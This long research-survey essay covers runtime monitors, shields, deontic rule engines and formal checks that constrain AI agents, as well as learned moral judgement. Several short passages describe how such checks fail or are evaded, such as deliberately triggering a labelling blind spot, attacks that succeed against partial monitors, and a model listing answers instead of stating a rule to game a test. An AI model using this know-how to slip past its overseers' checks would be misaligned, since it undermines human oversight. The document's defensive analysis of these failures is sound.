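Measuring the deadline in the agent's steps instead of seconds would make the rule enforceable. If the agent must send the notice within ten steps, the monitor can halt the agent before the tenth, so the deadline never arrives. But the security officer still gets no notice, so halting the agent satisfies the rule without achieving its purpose.

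### Holding actions back and adding new ones

A monitor can enforce more properties if it can suppress actions and insert others. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proved that such monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and some liveness properties.

One of their examples is the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. Suppose an agent requests two payments and then an audit. The monitor pretends to carry out the payments but holds them back. When the agent requests the audit, the run satisfies the rule, and the monitor releases all three actions in order. The monitor does not force the agent to request an audit, but no payment takes effect without one.

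The method works for "renewal" properties. An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when it keeps returning to points where everything so far is acceptable, and the monitor releases the suppressed actions at those points. The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is not a renewal property. A program could always open a new file before closing the last one, so that every file gets closed but one is always open. The monitor would then never reach a point where it could release the actions.

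Ligatti and colleagues also list actions that a monitor cannot handle in this way:

- It can't pretend to send an email if the program needs the reply before it can continue.
- It can't delay an action whose effect depends on when it happens.
- It can't insert an action that requires a secret key it does not have.

These limits matter for language-model agents. A layer could hold back a refund until the agent records the reason, but it could not hold back a question to a customer if the agent needs the answer.

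A shield has further options because it has a model of the environment as well as a record of the past. The shields in *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) enforce omega-regular specifications, a class that includes liveness properties such as "keep returning to the charging station". They intervene more strongly when necessary and otherwise leave the learned policy more freedom. They can also adapt to changed specifications while the agent runs.

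### Permissions that carry duties

Allow-or-deny engines decide whether an agent may act, but have no built-in way to express what it must do afterwards. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with AgenticRei, a rule engine for language-model agents. Its rules can permit or forbid an action, impose a duty, or waive a duty under certain conditions. Designers can also state which rule takes priority over another.

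In their main example, an agent may install software on the company's managed computers, but must then notify the chief information security officer. AgenticRei handles the request as follows:

1. It intercepts the tool call and reduces it to three items: who is acting, what the action is and what it affects.
2. The engine finds a rule that permits the installation and a duty attached to that rule. If it had found no permission, or if the check had failed or timed out, it would have refused the request.
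3. The installation goes ahead. AgenticRei adds the text of the duty to the result that the agent receives.
4. A separate component records the duty with a deadline. If the agent has not fulfilled it by then, the component triggers an escalation.

Another example combines priorities and waivers. A payments agent may not make high-value payments on its own. A higher-ranked rule permits a payment if the treasury has approved it, but the payment must then be reported to the US financial-crime authority within 15 days. A waiver cancels this reporting duty if the other party is legally exempt.

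| High-value payment | Verdict | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| No treasury approval | refused | none |
| Approved, ordinary recipient | allowed | within 15 days |
| Approved, exempt recipient | allowed | waived |

The approval counts only if it comes from the authority named in the rules. The printed rules permit approved payments and block everything else by default, so on their own they would also block small, routine payments.

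AgenticRei guarantees that the duty is created, but not that the agent fulfils it. Joshi and colleagues state explicitly that the system issues the duty automatically, tracks the deadline and leaves a record for auditors. For a simple notice, a stronger design would have the layer send it directly, which is an insertion in Ligatti and colleagues' sense. Joshi and colleagues are working on automating more of the enforcement. They also plan to accept signed receipts as proof, so that the security officer's system could confirm that the notice arrived.

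AgenticRei is a prototype that Joshi and colleagues demonstrate through examples. In preliminary measurements on one machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds. The prototype only simulates credential checks, and its integration with production agent software is unfinished. Nobody has yet tested how often agents fulfil the duties they receive.

### Rules that tell a robot what to do

The exercise robot's rules belong to a family called SLEEC, which stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Each rule has a default response and may have a series of exceptions, each with its own response. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, illustrate the form with a firefighting drone:

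- When the camera starts, sound the alarm,
- unless a person is nearby, in which case fly home,
- unless the temperature is above 35 °C, in which case the rule requires nothing.

An alarm close to a person would be antisocial, but high temperatures suggest a fire, so the drone should not have to leave. An exception takes effect only if all the conditions before it also hold. If C₀ is the trigger, C₁ and C₂ are the two exceptions, and O₀, O₁ and O₂ are the responses, the rule means:

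- C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ → O₁
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ → O₂

If it is hot but nobody is nearby, the drone therefore still sounds the alarm.

Engineers translate the rules into a formal model that a computer can run alongside the robot. A monitor turns sensor data into conditions such as "person nearby". An enforcer runs the model to find the current duties, and an executor turns these into tasks for the robot. On the exercise robot, these tasks override the robot's planned actions, so the layer can start actions as well as prevent them. Before deployment, engineers can check the model for clashes, such as duties to open and close a door at the same time. Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) extend the language with delayed responses and with clauses that temporarily suspend a rule.

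The rules can include deadlines with a fallback. At mealtimes, the exercise robot follows this rule for patients who are not ready to eat:

| Patient's condition | Robot's duty |
|---|---|
| Awake | remind the patient to eat |
| Asleep, but not in REM sleep | wake the patient gently within 5 minutes, otherwise alert a nurse |
| In REM sleep | let the patient sleep and inform a nurse |
| In REM sleep and at risk of dangerously low blood sugar | alert a nurse |

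The fallback in the second row is a contrary-to-duty obligation with a timer. If the robot has not woken the patient in time, it must get help.

The order of the exceptions creates a gap. Low blood sugar is the last exception, so it counts only if the patient is in REM sleep. A patient who is awake and at risk gets only a reminder to eat. De Sanctis and colleagues accept a similar limitation in their exercise rule and say that the robot's ordinary programming should handle severe physical problems.

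De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system with nine rules, both in simulation and on a real robot, and report that it effectively ensured adherence to the ethical principles and added negligible time. But tests of adherence would not expose the gap in the mealtime rule, because a robot that only reminds the patient is following the rule as written.

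## Where do the rules and the facts they depend on come from?

The guarantee that a formal layer gives is conditional:

(the rules express what was meant) ∧ (the facts are right) → (the verdict is right)

A theorem prover or solver guarantees only that a conclusion follows from the rules and facts it is given. It cannot detect that the norm base is missing an exception, or that a ticket recorded as refundable is actually non-refundable. Even Agent-C's 100% conformance depends on the rules being complete and the recorded facts being correct.

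Legal practice treats the two conditions as separate tasks. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) distinguishes three processes. Interpretation turns a legal text into norms, qualification establishes the facts of a case in legal terms, and assessment applies the norms to the facts. A computer can do the assessment without ambiguity, but the other two involve judgment, and people dispute them in court. In a runtime layer, interpretation corresponds to writing the norm base, and qualification corresponds to designing the labelling function.

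### Rules written by experts

eFLINT is a language for norms that a computer can execute. Its designers intend it for software experts, while legal experts use a companion language, FLINT. A legal expert goes through the source sentence by sentence and copies fragments of it into frames. In a simplified example about marriage law, the frame for "assisting with the contracting of a valid marriage" names who may act (an ordinary or a priest), what they act on (a marriage attempt) and who else is involved (the spouses). It also states the effect, which is to end the attempt and create a valid marriage. Because the frames reuse the words of the law, a reviewer can compare the two.

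The language separates what someone can physically do, what they are permitted to do, and what they have the legal power to do. For example, an employee might have the legal power to sign a purchase agreement for the company without having permission to do so. If the employee signs anyway, the company has a duty to pay even though the employee broke a rule. A rule that only allows or denies an action can't represent one that is both forbidden and legally binding.

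Van Binsbergen and colleagues draw on 11 software systems that use eFLINT, one of which is in operational use. They argue that no system can prevent every legal violation by design, because people interpret the same norm differently, norms conflict, and some duties require a user to act. They therefore want systems that can also detect violations and respond with penalties or compensation. The work needs both lawyers and programmers, who have to revisit it whenever the law or its accepted interpretation changes.

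### Translation by language models

Language models could do much of this drafting. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) measures how well these models apply written rules, with and without translating the rules into logic. Its 6,232 tasks cover US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law, and 5,314 of them are about housing. Each task supplies the relevant rules, the facts of a case and a question. The model either answers directly or writes a program in Prolog, a language in which programs consist of facts and if-then rules. If it writes a program, a Prolog interpreter computes the answer by running it.

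The researchers scored eight general-purpose models on 251 especially hard tasks. The table gives the best score any of them reached in each setting.

| Hard tasks | Direct answer | Prolog, no worked examples | Prolog, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed (35 tasks, accuracy) | 41.2% | 44.4% | 33.1% |
| Baggage fees (80 tasks, accuracy) | 37.8% | 40.2% | 90.8% |
| Claims about tax law (30 tasks, macro-F1) | 70.0 | 52.7 | 48.5 |
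| Immigration appeals (28 tasks, macro-F1) | 71.5 | 65.9 | 63.1 |
| Housing law (78 tasks, macro-F1) | 32.1 | 46.0 | 46.8 |

Macro-F1 combines a model's scores on each of two possible answers. Random guessing scores about 50 if both answers are equally common. Translation into Prolog helped with baggage fees and housing law, but direct answers were better for immigration appeals and claims about tax law. Most of the differences are uncertain because each row has so few tasks. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the best tax score runs from about 29% to 60%.

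Worked examples made the largest difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 5.7% of the baggage fees right without them and 85.8% with them. The baggage policy is the same in every case, so an example may already contain much of the translation. But examples did not reliably help with tax owed, even though those cases also share one statute.

All eight models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. The models also had to translate the rules afresh for every case, whereas engineers building a runtime layer can translate a written policy once, review the result and reuse it.

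Dou and colleagues examined hard cases in which o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 all failed on every attempt. In housing law, at least 93% of these failures came from applying the wrong rule, while in baggage fees most came from mistakes with arithmetic or thresholds. Many of the faulty programs ran normally and returned a wrong answer, so a user would have had no warning.

Further training raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, from 15.9% to 60.4% on baggage fees with worked examples, but its score on tax owed stayed below 10% under every training method.

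### Letting the model search the statute

Statutes are long, and most of their provisions are irrelevant to any one case. *DAR* (2026), a follow-up by Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, puts the statute in a file that the model can search with ordinary command-line tools. The model can also run Python for the arithmetic but does not have to translate the rules into logic.

GPT-5.2's score on tax owed rose from 30% to 60% with Terminus-KIRA, one of the programs used to run the agents, and GPT-5.1's rose from 54% to 69%. Qwen3.5-35B, a small open-weight model, fell from 34% to 11%. The researchers conclude that searching helps frontier models and harms open-weight ones. The largest Qwen3.5 model is a clear exception, rising from 53% to 77%, the highest score of all. Open-weight models also ran out of time in about a quarter of their trials with Terminus-KIRA, and each timeout counted as a wrong answer,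 so some of their losses may reflect slow computing rather than poor reasoning.

Scores from the two papers are not comparable. GPT-5.1 got 16% of the hard tax calculations right in DeonticBench and 54% in the follow-up when answering directly.

### Learning norms from behaviour

Some norms are not written down. Alcaraz reviews 15 years of work on norm mining, which extracts norms from records of behaviour, from interaction or from text. Many methods treat a behaviour as a possible norm if it occurs often enough. Others look for sanctions, or for words such as "must" in contracts. One tool that extracts norms from software bug reports had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.74, so about a quarter of the norms it reported were wrong and it missed about a quarter of the real ones.

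Prohibitions are hard to learn from observation because, if everyone obeys a ban, the data contain no violations or punishments. An agent that learns by trial and error can discover the ban, but only by breaking it. Some methods also fail to distinguish one person's habits from the norms of a group.

A Bayesian method in the review compares how likely the observations are with and without a norm. Suppose people would avoid a lawn 95% of the time if there were a norm against walking on it, and 50% of the time otherwise. If ten people in a row avoid it, the odds of the norm rise by a factor of (0.95/0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 613. But if the lawn is muddy and people would avoid it 95% of the time even without a norm, the factor is 1 and the observations provide no evidence. The result therefore depends on what the designer assumes people would do without the norm.

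Alcaraz's own algorithm, ARIA, learns exceptions to a norm, but the norm itself has to come from a person or another method. ARIA takes a set of recorded decisions and builds a graph of arguments, the structure that the advisers in π-NoCCHIO use to debate whether a norm applies. One argument represents the decision, and each of the others is a fact about the situation, such as "the crossing was legal". Arguments can attack each other, and the graph predicts the decision if the argument representing it survives the attacks.

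The search starts with the decision alone and adds one attack at a time, looking for the graph with the lowest value of

h = wrong predictions + (number of attacks) / (number of possible arguments)²

The last term is less than 1, so it only breaks ties in favour of simpler graphs. Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine, a standard classifier whose decisions are harder to explain:

| Data | Support vector machine | ARIA |
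|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| Breast cancer | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| Heart disease | 57.8% | 79.3% |
| Iris flowers | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| Wines | 99.1% | 91.7% |
| Thyroid disease | 93.5% | 94.3% |
| Average | 89.5% | 91.5% |

Two variants of ARIA averaged 91.1% and 91.4%. ARIA's lead over the standard classifier comes entirely from the heart-disease data. Without that data, the classifier averages 95.9% and ARIA 93.9%. None of these datasets contains norms, so the results show that ARIA can learn readable rules but do not show whether it can recover the exceptions people recognise.

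In a further test, Alcaraz used 200 decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare. ARIA and the variant that also allows arguments to support each other both correctly predicted 98.4% of the test decisions, but they learned different exceptions. In ARIA's graph, a difference in the number of children could outweigh the fact that the people spared were crossing legally, while in the variant's graph nothing could outweigh it. Their equal accuracy gives no reason to prefer either graph, and even a perfect score would not settle whether a norm base should copy these choices.

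### Why a wrong rule can pass its tests

The usual way to validate a translated rule is to run it on cases with known answers. A language model wrote the reference Prolog programs in DeonticBench, and Dou and colleagues tested them this way. They accepted a program if it ran without errors and its final answer matched the known one, and gave the model a second attempt if it failed. People checked only a sample of the programs.

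A correct answer is weak evidence for a rule when only two answers are possible. A program that answered yes or no at random would pass on the first attempt half the time and within two attempts three-quarters of the time. Each program was also tested only on the case it was written for, so a misread exception that did not affect that case would go unnoticed.

Kamath and colleagues tested generated rules inside a working layer, Agent-C. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules from a shop's written policy, a list of tools, an example rule and a list of facts that the rules could look up. With Qwen3-8B as the agent on ordinary retail tasks, the generated rules gave 100% conformance and 42.11% utility, the same as the handwritten rules.

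The two sets of rules were not identical, though. Both versions of one rule require the agent to identify a customer before opening a customer's details. In the handwritten version, the details must belong to the customer whom the agent identified. The printed version of the generated rule appears to require only that the agent has identified somebody. Kamath and colleagues call both versions correct and note that the generated one adds checks that other rules already cover. Read literally, the two versions give these verdicts:

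| Sequence of calls | Handwritten rule | Generated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Open Alice's details without identifying anyone | block | block |
| Identify Alice, then open Alice's details | allow | allow |
| Identify Alice, then open Bob's details | block | allow |

Testing on only the first two sequences cannot distinguish the rules. Kamath and colleagues report this comparison for ordinary customers, who have little reason to ask for someone else's details, but not for the tasks where a customer tries to get around the policy.

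Better tests change one condition at a time, so that each condition and exception decides at least one case. Engineers can also have two people or models translate the policy independently, then ask a solver for a situation x in which the translations disagree:

allowed₁(x) ∧ ¬allowed₂(x), or ¬allowed₁(x) ∧ allowed₂(x)

For the rules above, the solver would find a case like Alice and Bob, and someone who knows the policy could decide which verdict is right. But if both translators misread the policy in the same way, the solver would find no such case.

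Rules learned from examples need another kind of check. A language model may list the answers ("plant 1 is toxic, plant 2 is safe") instead of stating the intended rule ("plants with purple leaves are toxic"), and both fit the examples perfectly. The test behind the *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* renames the objects and runs the rule again, so a list fails because it relies on the old names.

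### Why some facts are harder to label

Even a perfect norm base needs a labelling function to supply the facts. In Pac-Man, the coordinates determine whether a cell is occupied. Engineers can measure how often the labelling function is wrong by comparing its output with the game's own record.

"Is this private?" is much harder to answer. A patient's room number may be harmless on a delivery slip, but if the room is on a cancer ward, the number reveals something about the patient's health. Whether a message containing the number is private depends on who will read it, what they already know and what the patient agreed to. Most of this information is not in the message. Two hospital lawyers could have all of it and still disagree, and then there is no agreed record to measure errors against. The labelling function has to settle the disagreement somehow, so part of the interpretation takes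 place in software that someone reading the norm base never sees.

Facts can be encoded wrongly even when they are stated plainly. In DeonticBench's hard tax calculations without worked examples, 52% of the persistent failures came from choosing the right rule but encoding the wrong facts, such as the taxpayer's filing status. The share of errors caused by wrong facts can be larger when the facts come from sensors. Most of the robot arm's violations disappeared when the researchers replaced its camera-based estimates with exact positions.

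A fact can also be true when the layer checks it and false when the action takes effect. This caused Vegetarian Pac-Man's unrecorded violation, in which his own move made the blue ghost scared. The supervisor would have needed to predict the state after the move to catch it.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a labelling function detects private information 99% of the time, and an agent handles private information at 100 steps of a long task. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one miss is

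1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.366 = 0.634

The layer therefore misses something in about 63% of such tasks. That rate would fall to 1% only if the labelling function missed about one item in 10,000.

Errors are often not independent, which can greatly change the result. Suppose the labelling function always fails for one patient in a hundred, whose records use an unusual format, and never fails for the others. If each task concerns a single patient, the function still detects 99% of private items on average, but it misses all 100 items in 1% of tasks and none in the rest. An attacker who discovers the format can cause the failure deliberately, and the average is then a poor measure of the risk.

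### Splitting a clause into separate checks

One response is to use a different monitor for each kind of fact and keep track of how certain each verdict is. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, propose this for language-model agents that assist military staff. Their framework divides each clause of a written policy into three parts:

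⟨φ_S, φ_T, φ_Σ⟩

Here φ_S concerns where people, aircraft and data may go, φ_T the order and timing of actions, and φ_Σ the meaning of text.

In their main example, an agent organises medical evacuations. An aircraft that flies under the protective medical marking may not carry anything outside its medical function. The agent makes four calls:

1. It requests the marking. The temporal monitor records that the aircraft now has it.
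2. It plans a route across the front line. The spatial monitor finds this lawful for a protected flight.
3. It amends the cargo list. The cargo field still reads "cargo", but the free-text description mentions ammunition, which only the text monitor can pick up.
4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

No single monitor's output is enough to justify blocking the last call. Combined, the monitors' outputs show that a marked aircraft with ammunition on board is about to leave friendly airspace, so the framework blocks the call. Whether the flight would also count as perfidy, a war crime, depends on intent. The researchers do not try to infer intent and base the refusal only on the observable facts.

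The spatial monitor shows how much work can go into assigning a label such as "safe". Suppose a landing zone must be at least 4 km from a threat. A zone 3 km away breaks the rule, but another only 2.5 km away counts as safe because hills screen it from the threat. The monitor therefore looks for an exposed path between the zone and the threat instead of measuring the distance. Similarly, it treats a casualty record as at risk when an open channel leads from it to an unauthorised system, even before anyone sends the record.

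Verdicts can take four values, borrowed from an earlier monitoring logic called RV-LTL: true, presumably true, presumably false and false. An uncertain detection of ammunition by a text classifier therefore cannot produce a definite refusal. The combined verdict records the clause and the evidence behind it, so the person responsible can see the basis for a refusal.

The framework also tries each call on a copy of its world model before letting the call run, so it can check the state that would result. The Pac-Man supervisor did not do this. The check is only as reliable as the model's predictions of the call's effects.

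Missing information remains a weak point. If an object has no recorded location, any statement about where it is counts as false. This makes sense for a record that does not exist yet, since it cannot be in the wrong place. However, if a record exists but its location is missing from the data, the same convention would hide a violation.

Kekatos and colleagues tested the framework in simulations of medical evacuation, military supply and one civilian task. With all three monitors and a cautious blocking policy, no attack succeeded and they observed no false alarms. With only one or two of the monitors, a substantial share of the attacks succeeded. After a refusal, about four in five runs still reached a permitted outcome. The researchers also note that the protection fails if the agent has tools that the monitors do not cover or if somebody forges the evidence.

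## Should logic check moral decisions or make them?

Logic can derive what an agent should do, or it can test what the agent proposes to do. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically, have defended both uses. Others have trained models on people's moral judgements, with little or no logic.

### Deriving decisions from an ethical code

Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello set out a logicist programme in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006). Human overseers choose an ethical code, and engineers write it in a deontic logic. The robot may take only actions it can prove permissible under the code. It must also perform obligatory actions, as far as conflicts allow, and be able to explain its proofs in ordinary English. Overseers can use the same logic beforehand to check what a code would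 lead to, such as whether it would let a hospital robot end a patient's life support.

This programme already includes a check, because the robot tests each action against the code. It differs from the Pac-Man supervisor in how it treats an action *a* when nothing follows about *a* from the norm base:

- The logicist robot may do *a* only if it can prove that *a* is permissible.
- The supervised agent may do *a* unless the prover shows that *a* is forbidden.

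Suppose a hospital's norm base contains only a ban on ending life support without authorisation, and a robot considers opening a window. The logicist robot leaves the window shut, while the supervised agent may open it. A logicist norm base therefore has to cover everything the robot might need to do, unless it includes a general rule permitting whatever is not forbidden.

Other researchers derive decisions with logic programming, the approach behind Prolog. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya used it to model trolley problems, where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes in a way that kills one. Their program works out what each intervention would cause and rejects any that uses a person's death as the means of saving the others, such as pushing a man in front of the trolley. It does not reject diverting the trolley onto a side track, because the death there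 is a side effect. It then compares the outcomes of the remaining interventions.

In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (2017), Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia put causal reasoning, the theory of the good and the theory of the right in separate modules, so researchers can replace one ethical theory with another. Neufeld and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, nobody had combined this kind of logic programming with reinforcement learning. The answer-set filter for Pac-Man followed a year later.

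Programs like these reason about situations that their designers have described completely. Alcaraz points out that deontic reasoning often works poorly in large, uncertain environments, where the consequences of an action are unclear. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) emphasises a philosophical obstacle: no ethical theory is accepted widely enough for engineers simply to implement it.

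### Testing decisions made elsewhere

Neufeld and colleagues use a taxonomy by the philosopher James Moor to describe their aim. In it, an "explicit ethical agent" reasons about values or norms itself, while other machines only have their actions constrained to avoid unethical outcomes. The researchers don't call their result a moral agent because the Pac-Man supervisor reasons explicitly about norms but the policy it supervises does not.

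Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues used logic both to make moral decisions and to check them in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016). Their agent chooses among plans, for example when an unmanned aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Each plan lists the ethical principles it would violate, and a ranking of the principles determines which plan is least bad. Before deployment, a model checker explores the agent's possible runs to prove that it never selects a plan when a less unethical one is available. The proof doesn't establish that the ranking itself is right. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that their supervisor could also serve as a last-minute check on an ethical planner from the same line of research.

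The most ambitious proposal for checking comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want advanced AI systems to come with quantitative safety guarantees, which would rest on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable;
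- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives a bound on the probability that it does not.

They argue that testing alone cannot provide such guarantees. For instance, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of release.

The design resembles a shield but is meant for far more complicated settings. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a specification that forbids any action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. This requires formal definitions of harm and causation, and they acknowledge that neither is easy to formalise in general, though theoretical proposals exist. They also suggest using several specifications at once, and say that collective deliberation should ideally determine which risks are acceptable.

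### Replies to the guaranteed-safety proposal

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Dickson's example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had verified properties of its onboard software but had no proof that the landing would succeed.

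*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but replies that the model has to be sound and doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself, and that is enough if the safety proof needs only the limit. A runtime monitor can also compare the model's predictions with incoming data and switch to a more cautious controller when they diverge.

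This is a good answer to doubts about the facts, at least where engineers can find such bounds. It is less help with doubts about the specification, because engineers can't detect an omission in a definition of harm by taking measurements, as they can an error in a temperature model.

### Learning judgement from people

In the Delphi experiment, Liwei Jiang and colleagues instead trained a language model on 1.7 million moral judgements from crowd workers, so that it could judge situations described in everyday language. It could learn, for example, that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is not, without anyone writing a rule about fake news.

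Jiang and colleagues published their latest results in *Investigating Machine Moral Judgement Through the Delphi Experiment* (2025). Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues summarise them in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) as showing high accuracy but systematic biases. Accuracy here means agreement with human judgements, so a model can score well while reproducing a bias that its judges share. Jiang and colleagues also combined Delphi with symbolic moral reasoning, using graphs of constraints that people can inspect. The combination was more consistent than Delphi alone and handled scenarios designed to mislead it better.

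Delphi is good at recognising what matters in an ordinary description of a situation, which is the hardest part of the problem for formal layers. The gain from adding symbolic reasoning suggests that learned judgement and logic can correct each other. But Delphi only judges descriptions, so these results don't show how an agent guided by it would behave over a long task.

### Why checking is attractive

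A system that only checks decisions can work with far fewer norms than one that derives every decision. The Pac-Man supervisor bans eating ghosts, but it has no norm about food pellets and needs no theory of how to play well. The trained policy chooses among the moves the ban allows. It also plans routes and judges opponents' movements, which it does better than the supervisor could.

Separating the norms from the policy also helps people who want to examine or challenge a decision. Jahn and colleagues criticise designs that compress practical goals and moral constraints into one policy, a fault they call the "flattening problem". If an agent built this way behaves badly, an auditor can't tell whether it misjudged the situation or gave a norm too little weight, and someone who objects to the norm has nothing specific to challenge. Verifying the agent's moral behaviour also means verifying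 the whole policy.

However, they criticise rule-based layers, including the Pac-Man supervisor, for needing a fixed set of rules, written in advance, that captures the full moral complexity of a setting. This criticism is partly unfair, since engineers can edit the supervisor's norm base at any time without retraining the agent. But Neufeld and colleagues revised the norm base by hand, and they list automating this as future work.

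### Is checking still cheaper in ethics?

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Factoring 8,633 may require trying many primes, but one multiplication confirms that it equals 89 × 97. Similarly, a computer can check a formal proof line by line, however hard the proof was to discover. AI now writes long machine-checked proofs, including one of 17 million lines that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). AI makes proofs easier to produce, but it does not settle what the specification should be.

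Checking an action against a finished norm base can take similarly little computation. The Pac-Man policy needed 250 games of training, while the prover reaches its conclusions in about a millisecond. But the check only determines whether the action complies with that norm base, not whether it is right.

Suppose two ethics committees write norms for an AI therapist. One puts confidentiality first and the other puts the patient's safety first. When a patient confides a plan for self-harm, a prover could quickly certify keeping it confidential under the first set of norms and reporting it to the emergency services under the second, and both proofs would be valid. In mathematics, people usually agree on the statement before they look for a proof, but these committees disagree about the statement itself. Alcaraz quotes the philosopher Chaïm Perelman making a similar point, that people who oppose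 each other over a decision disagree about matters such as which rule applies and have not made an error of logic.

The cost of a check also depends on the kind of norm. To test whether an action breaks a ban, a layer needs to examine only that action. If the norm is to do the best thing available, action *a* complies only if

value(a) ≥ value(b) for every available action b

The layer then has to evaluate all the alternatives, which is as much work as finding the best action. The supervisor has this problem on a smaller scale when it has to score every move to find the least bad one. Norms about distant consequences also require a lot of computation. The shield for the largest Pac-Man maze took 5.5 hours to compute.

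Could caution make up for a lack of agreement? By analogy with a sound world model, a layer could allow only the actions that every reasonable norm base allows:

allowed(s) = allowed₁(s) ∩ allowed₂(s) ∩ …

This works when some option is acceptable to everyone, as when a delivery robot can avoid a disputed shortcut by taking a longer route. In the therapist's case, one committee forbids reporting and the other forbids staying silent, so no option is acceptable to both, and being more cautious about one duty means being less cautious about the other.

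Checking decisions therefore remains easier than making them for prohibitions that people broadly agree on and that concern the action itself or its immediate effects. This covers many useful rules, such as a ban on cancelling a reservation that the agent has not looked up, but not most of the dilemmas usually discussed in machine ethics.

### When a check becomes a decision

If a layer removes four of an agent's five options, the agent has no decision left to make. When Pac-Man was trapped between two ghosts and the supervisor returned only "stop", the logic had chosen the move. The same component can lightly constrain the agent's choice or determine it entirely, depending on how many actions comply at that moment.

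The cases with few or no compliant actions also tend to be the morally difficult ones. When no action complies, the layer must rank violations, and any ranking is a moral judgement, even a simple count of broken rules. Dennis and Fisher's planner uses a ranking that people can read and dispute. The judgement is harder to see in a score that depends on how engineers happened to divide up the norms.

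People also make moral judgements when they write the norm base. Neufeld and colleagues ask whether machine ethicists and engineers have the right to make these judgements, given that support for ethical principles varies across cultures and over time. Making the norms easy to replace doesn't settle who should choose them.

These objections show that a system with a check still depends on moral judgement. The distinction is still useful because the two approaches place that judgement differently. With a check, people make most of the moral judgements in advance and write them down, and the learned agent is free to choose among the actions the norms allow. A system that derives every action from principles leaves the agent no such freedom, so a gap or error in the principles can affect everything it does.

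### Can moral relevance be written down?

Moral particularists raise a deeper objection, which applies to both uses of logic. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), the particularist Jonathan Dancy argues that a fact can be a reason for an action in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. If you borrowed a book from someone, you normally have a reason to return it to them. But if you learn that the lender stole it from a library, that reason seems to vanish. The pleasure an action gives someone usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. If moral relevance shifts like this from case to case, no finite list of rules can capture it.

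A simple rule such as "always return what you borrow" clearly fails this test. Defeasible rules do better because they hold only by default. The philosopher John Horty, in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), treats a reason as a default rule that connects a fact to an action, and distinguishes two ways for it to fail. A stronger reason can outweigh it, or a further fact can exclude it from consideration altogether. The book example needs both:

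| Situation | What happens to "you borrowed it, so return it to the lender" |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loan | The rule holds |
| A friend needs emergency help at the hour you promised to return it | A stronger reason outweighs the rule, but you still owe the lender an explanation |
| The lender stole the book | The rule is excluded, and you owe the lender nothing |

In Horty's notation, the last row needs another rule, stolen → Out(δ), where δ is the rule about returning books and Out(δ) means that δ no longer provides a reason. A system made only of general rules can therefore represent facts whose relevance changes with context. This defeats the argument that changing relevance by itself makes moral rules impossible.

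A particularist can reply that the list of exceptions has no end. Perhaps the library had discarded the book, or the lender stole it to save it from a fire. Defeasible logic makes each exception easy to add, but someone has to think of it first. The disagreement depends on whether new exceptions become rarer as the list grows. If they do, an incomplete norm base may be good enough for a limited setting, such as processing refunds. There is less reason to expect this in open-ended settings.

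### GRACE: reasons, choices and a guard

GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt, is an attempt by Jahn and colleagues to combine explicit moral reasoning with learned choice. It divides each decision among three modules. If o is what the system observes, the process is

Φ = MoralModule(o)
proposal = DecisionModule(Φ, o)
action = Guard(proposal, Φ, o)

The moral module uses a logic based on Horty's to derive Φ, a set of permissible types of action, such as "report the risk of harm". The decision module contains the learned agent, which picks a type from Φ and proposes a concrete step towards it, such as dialling a particular number. The guard tests whether the step belongs to a permissible type. If it doesn't, the guard blocks the step and may request another.

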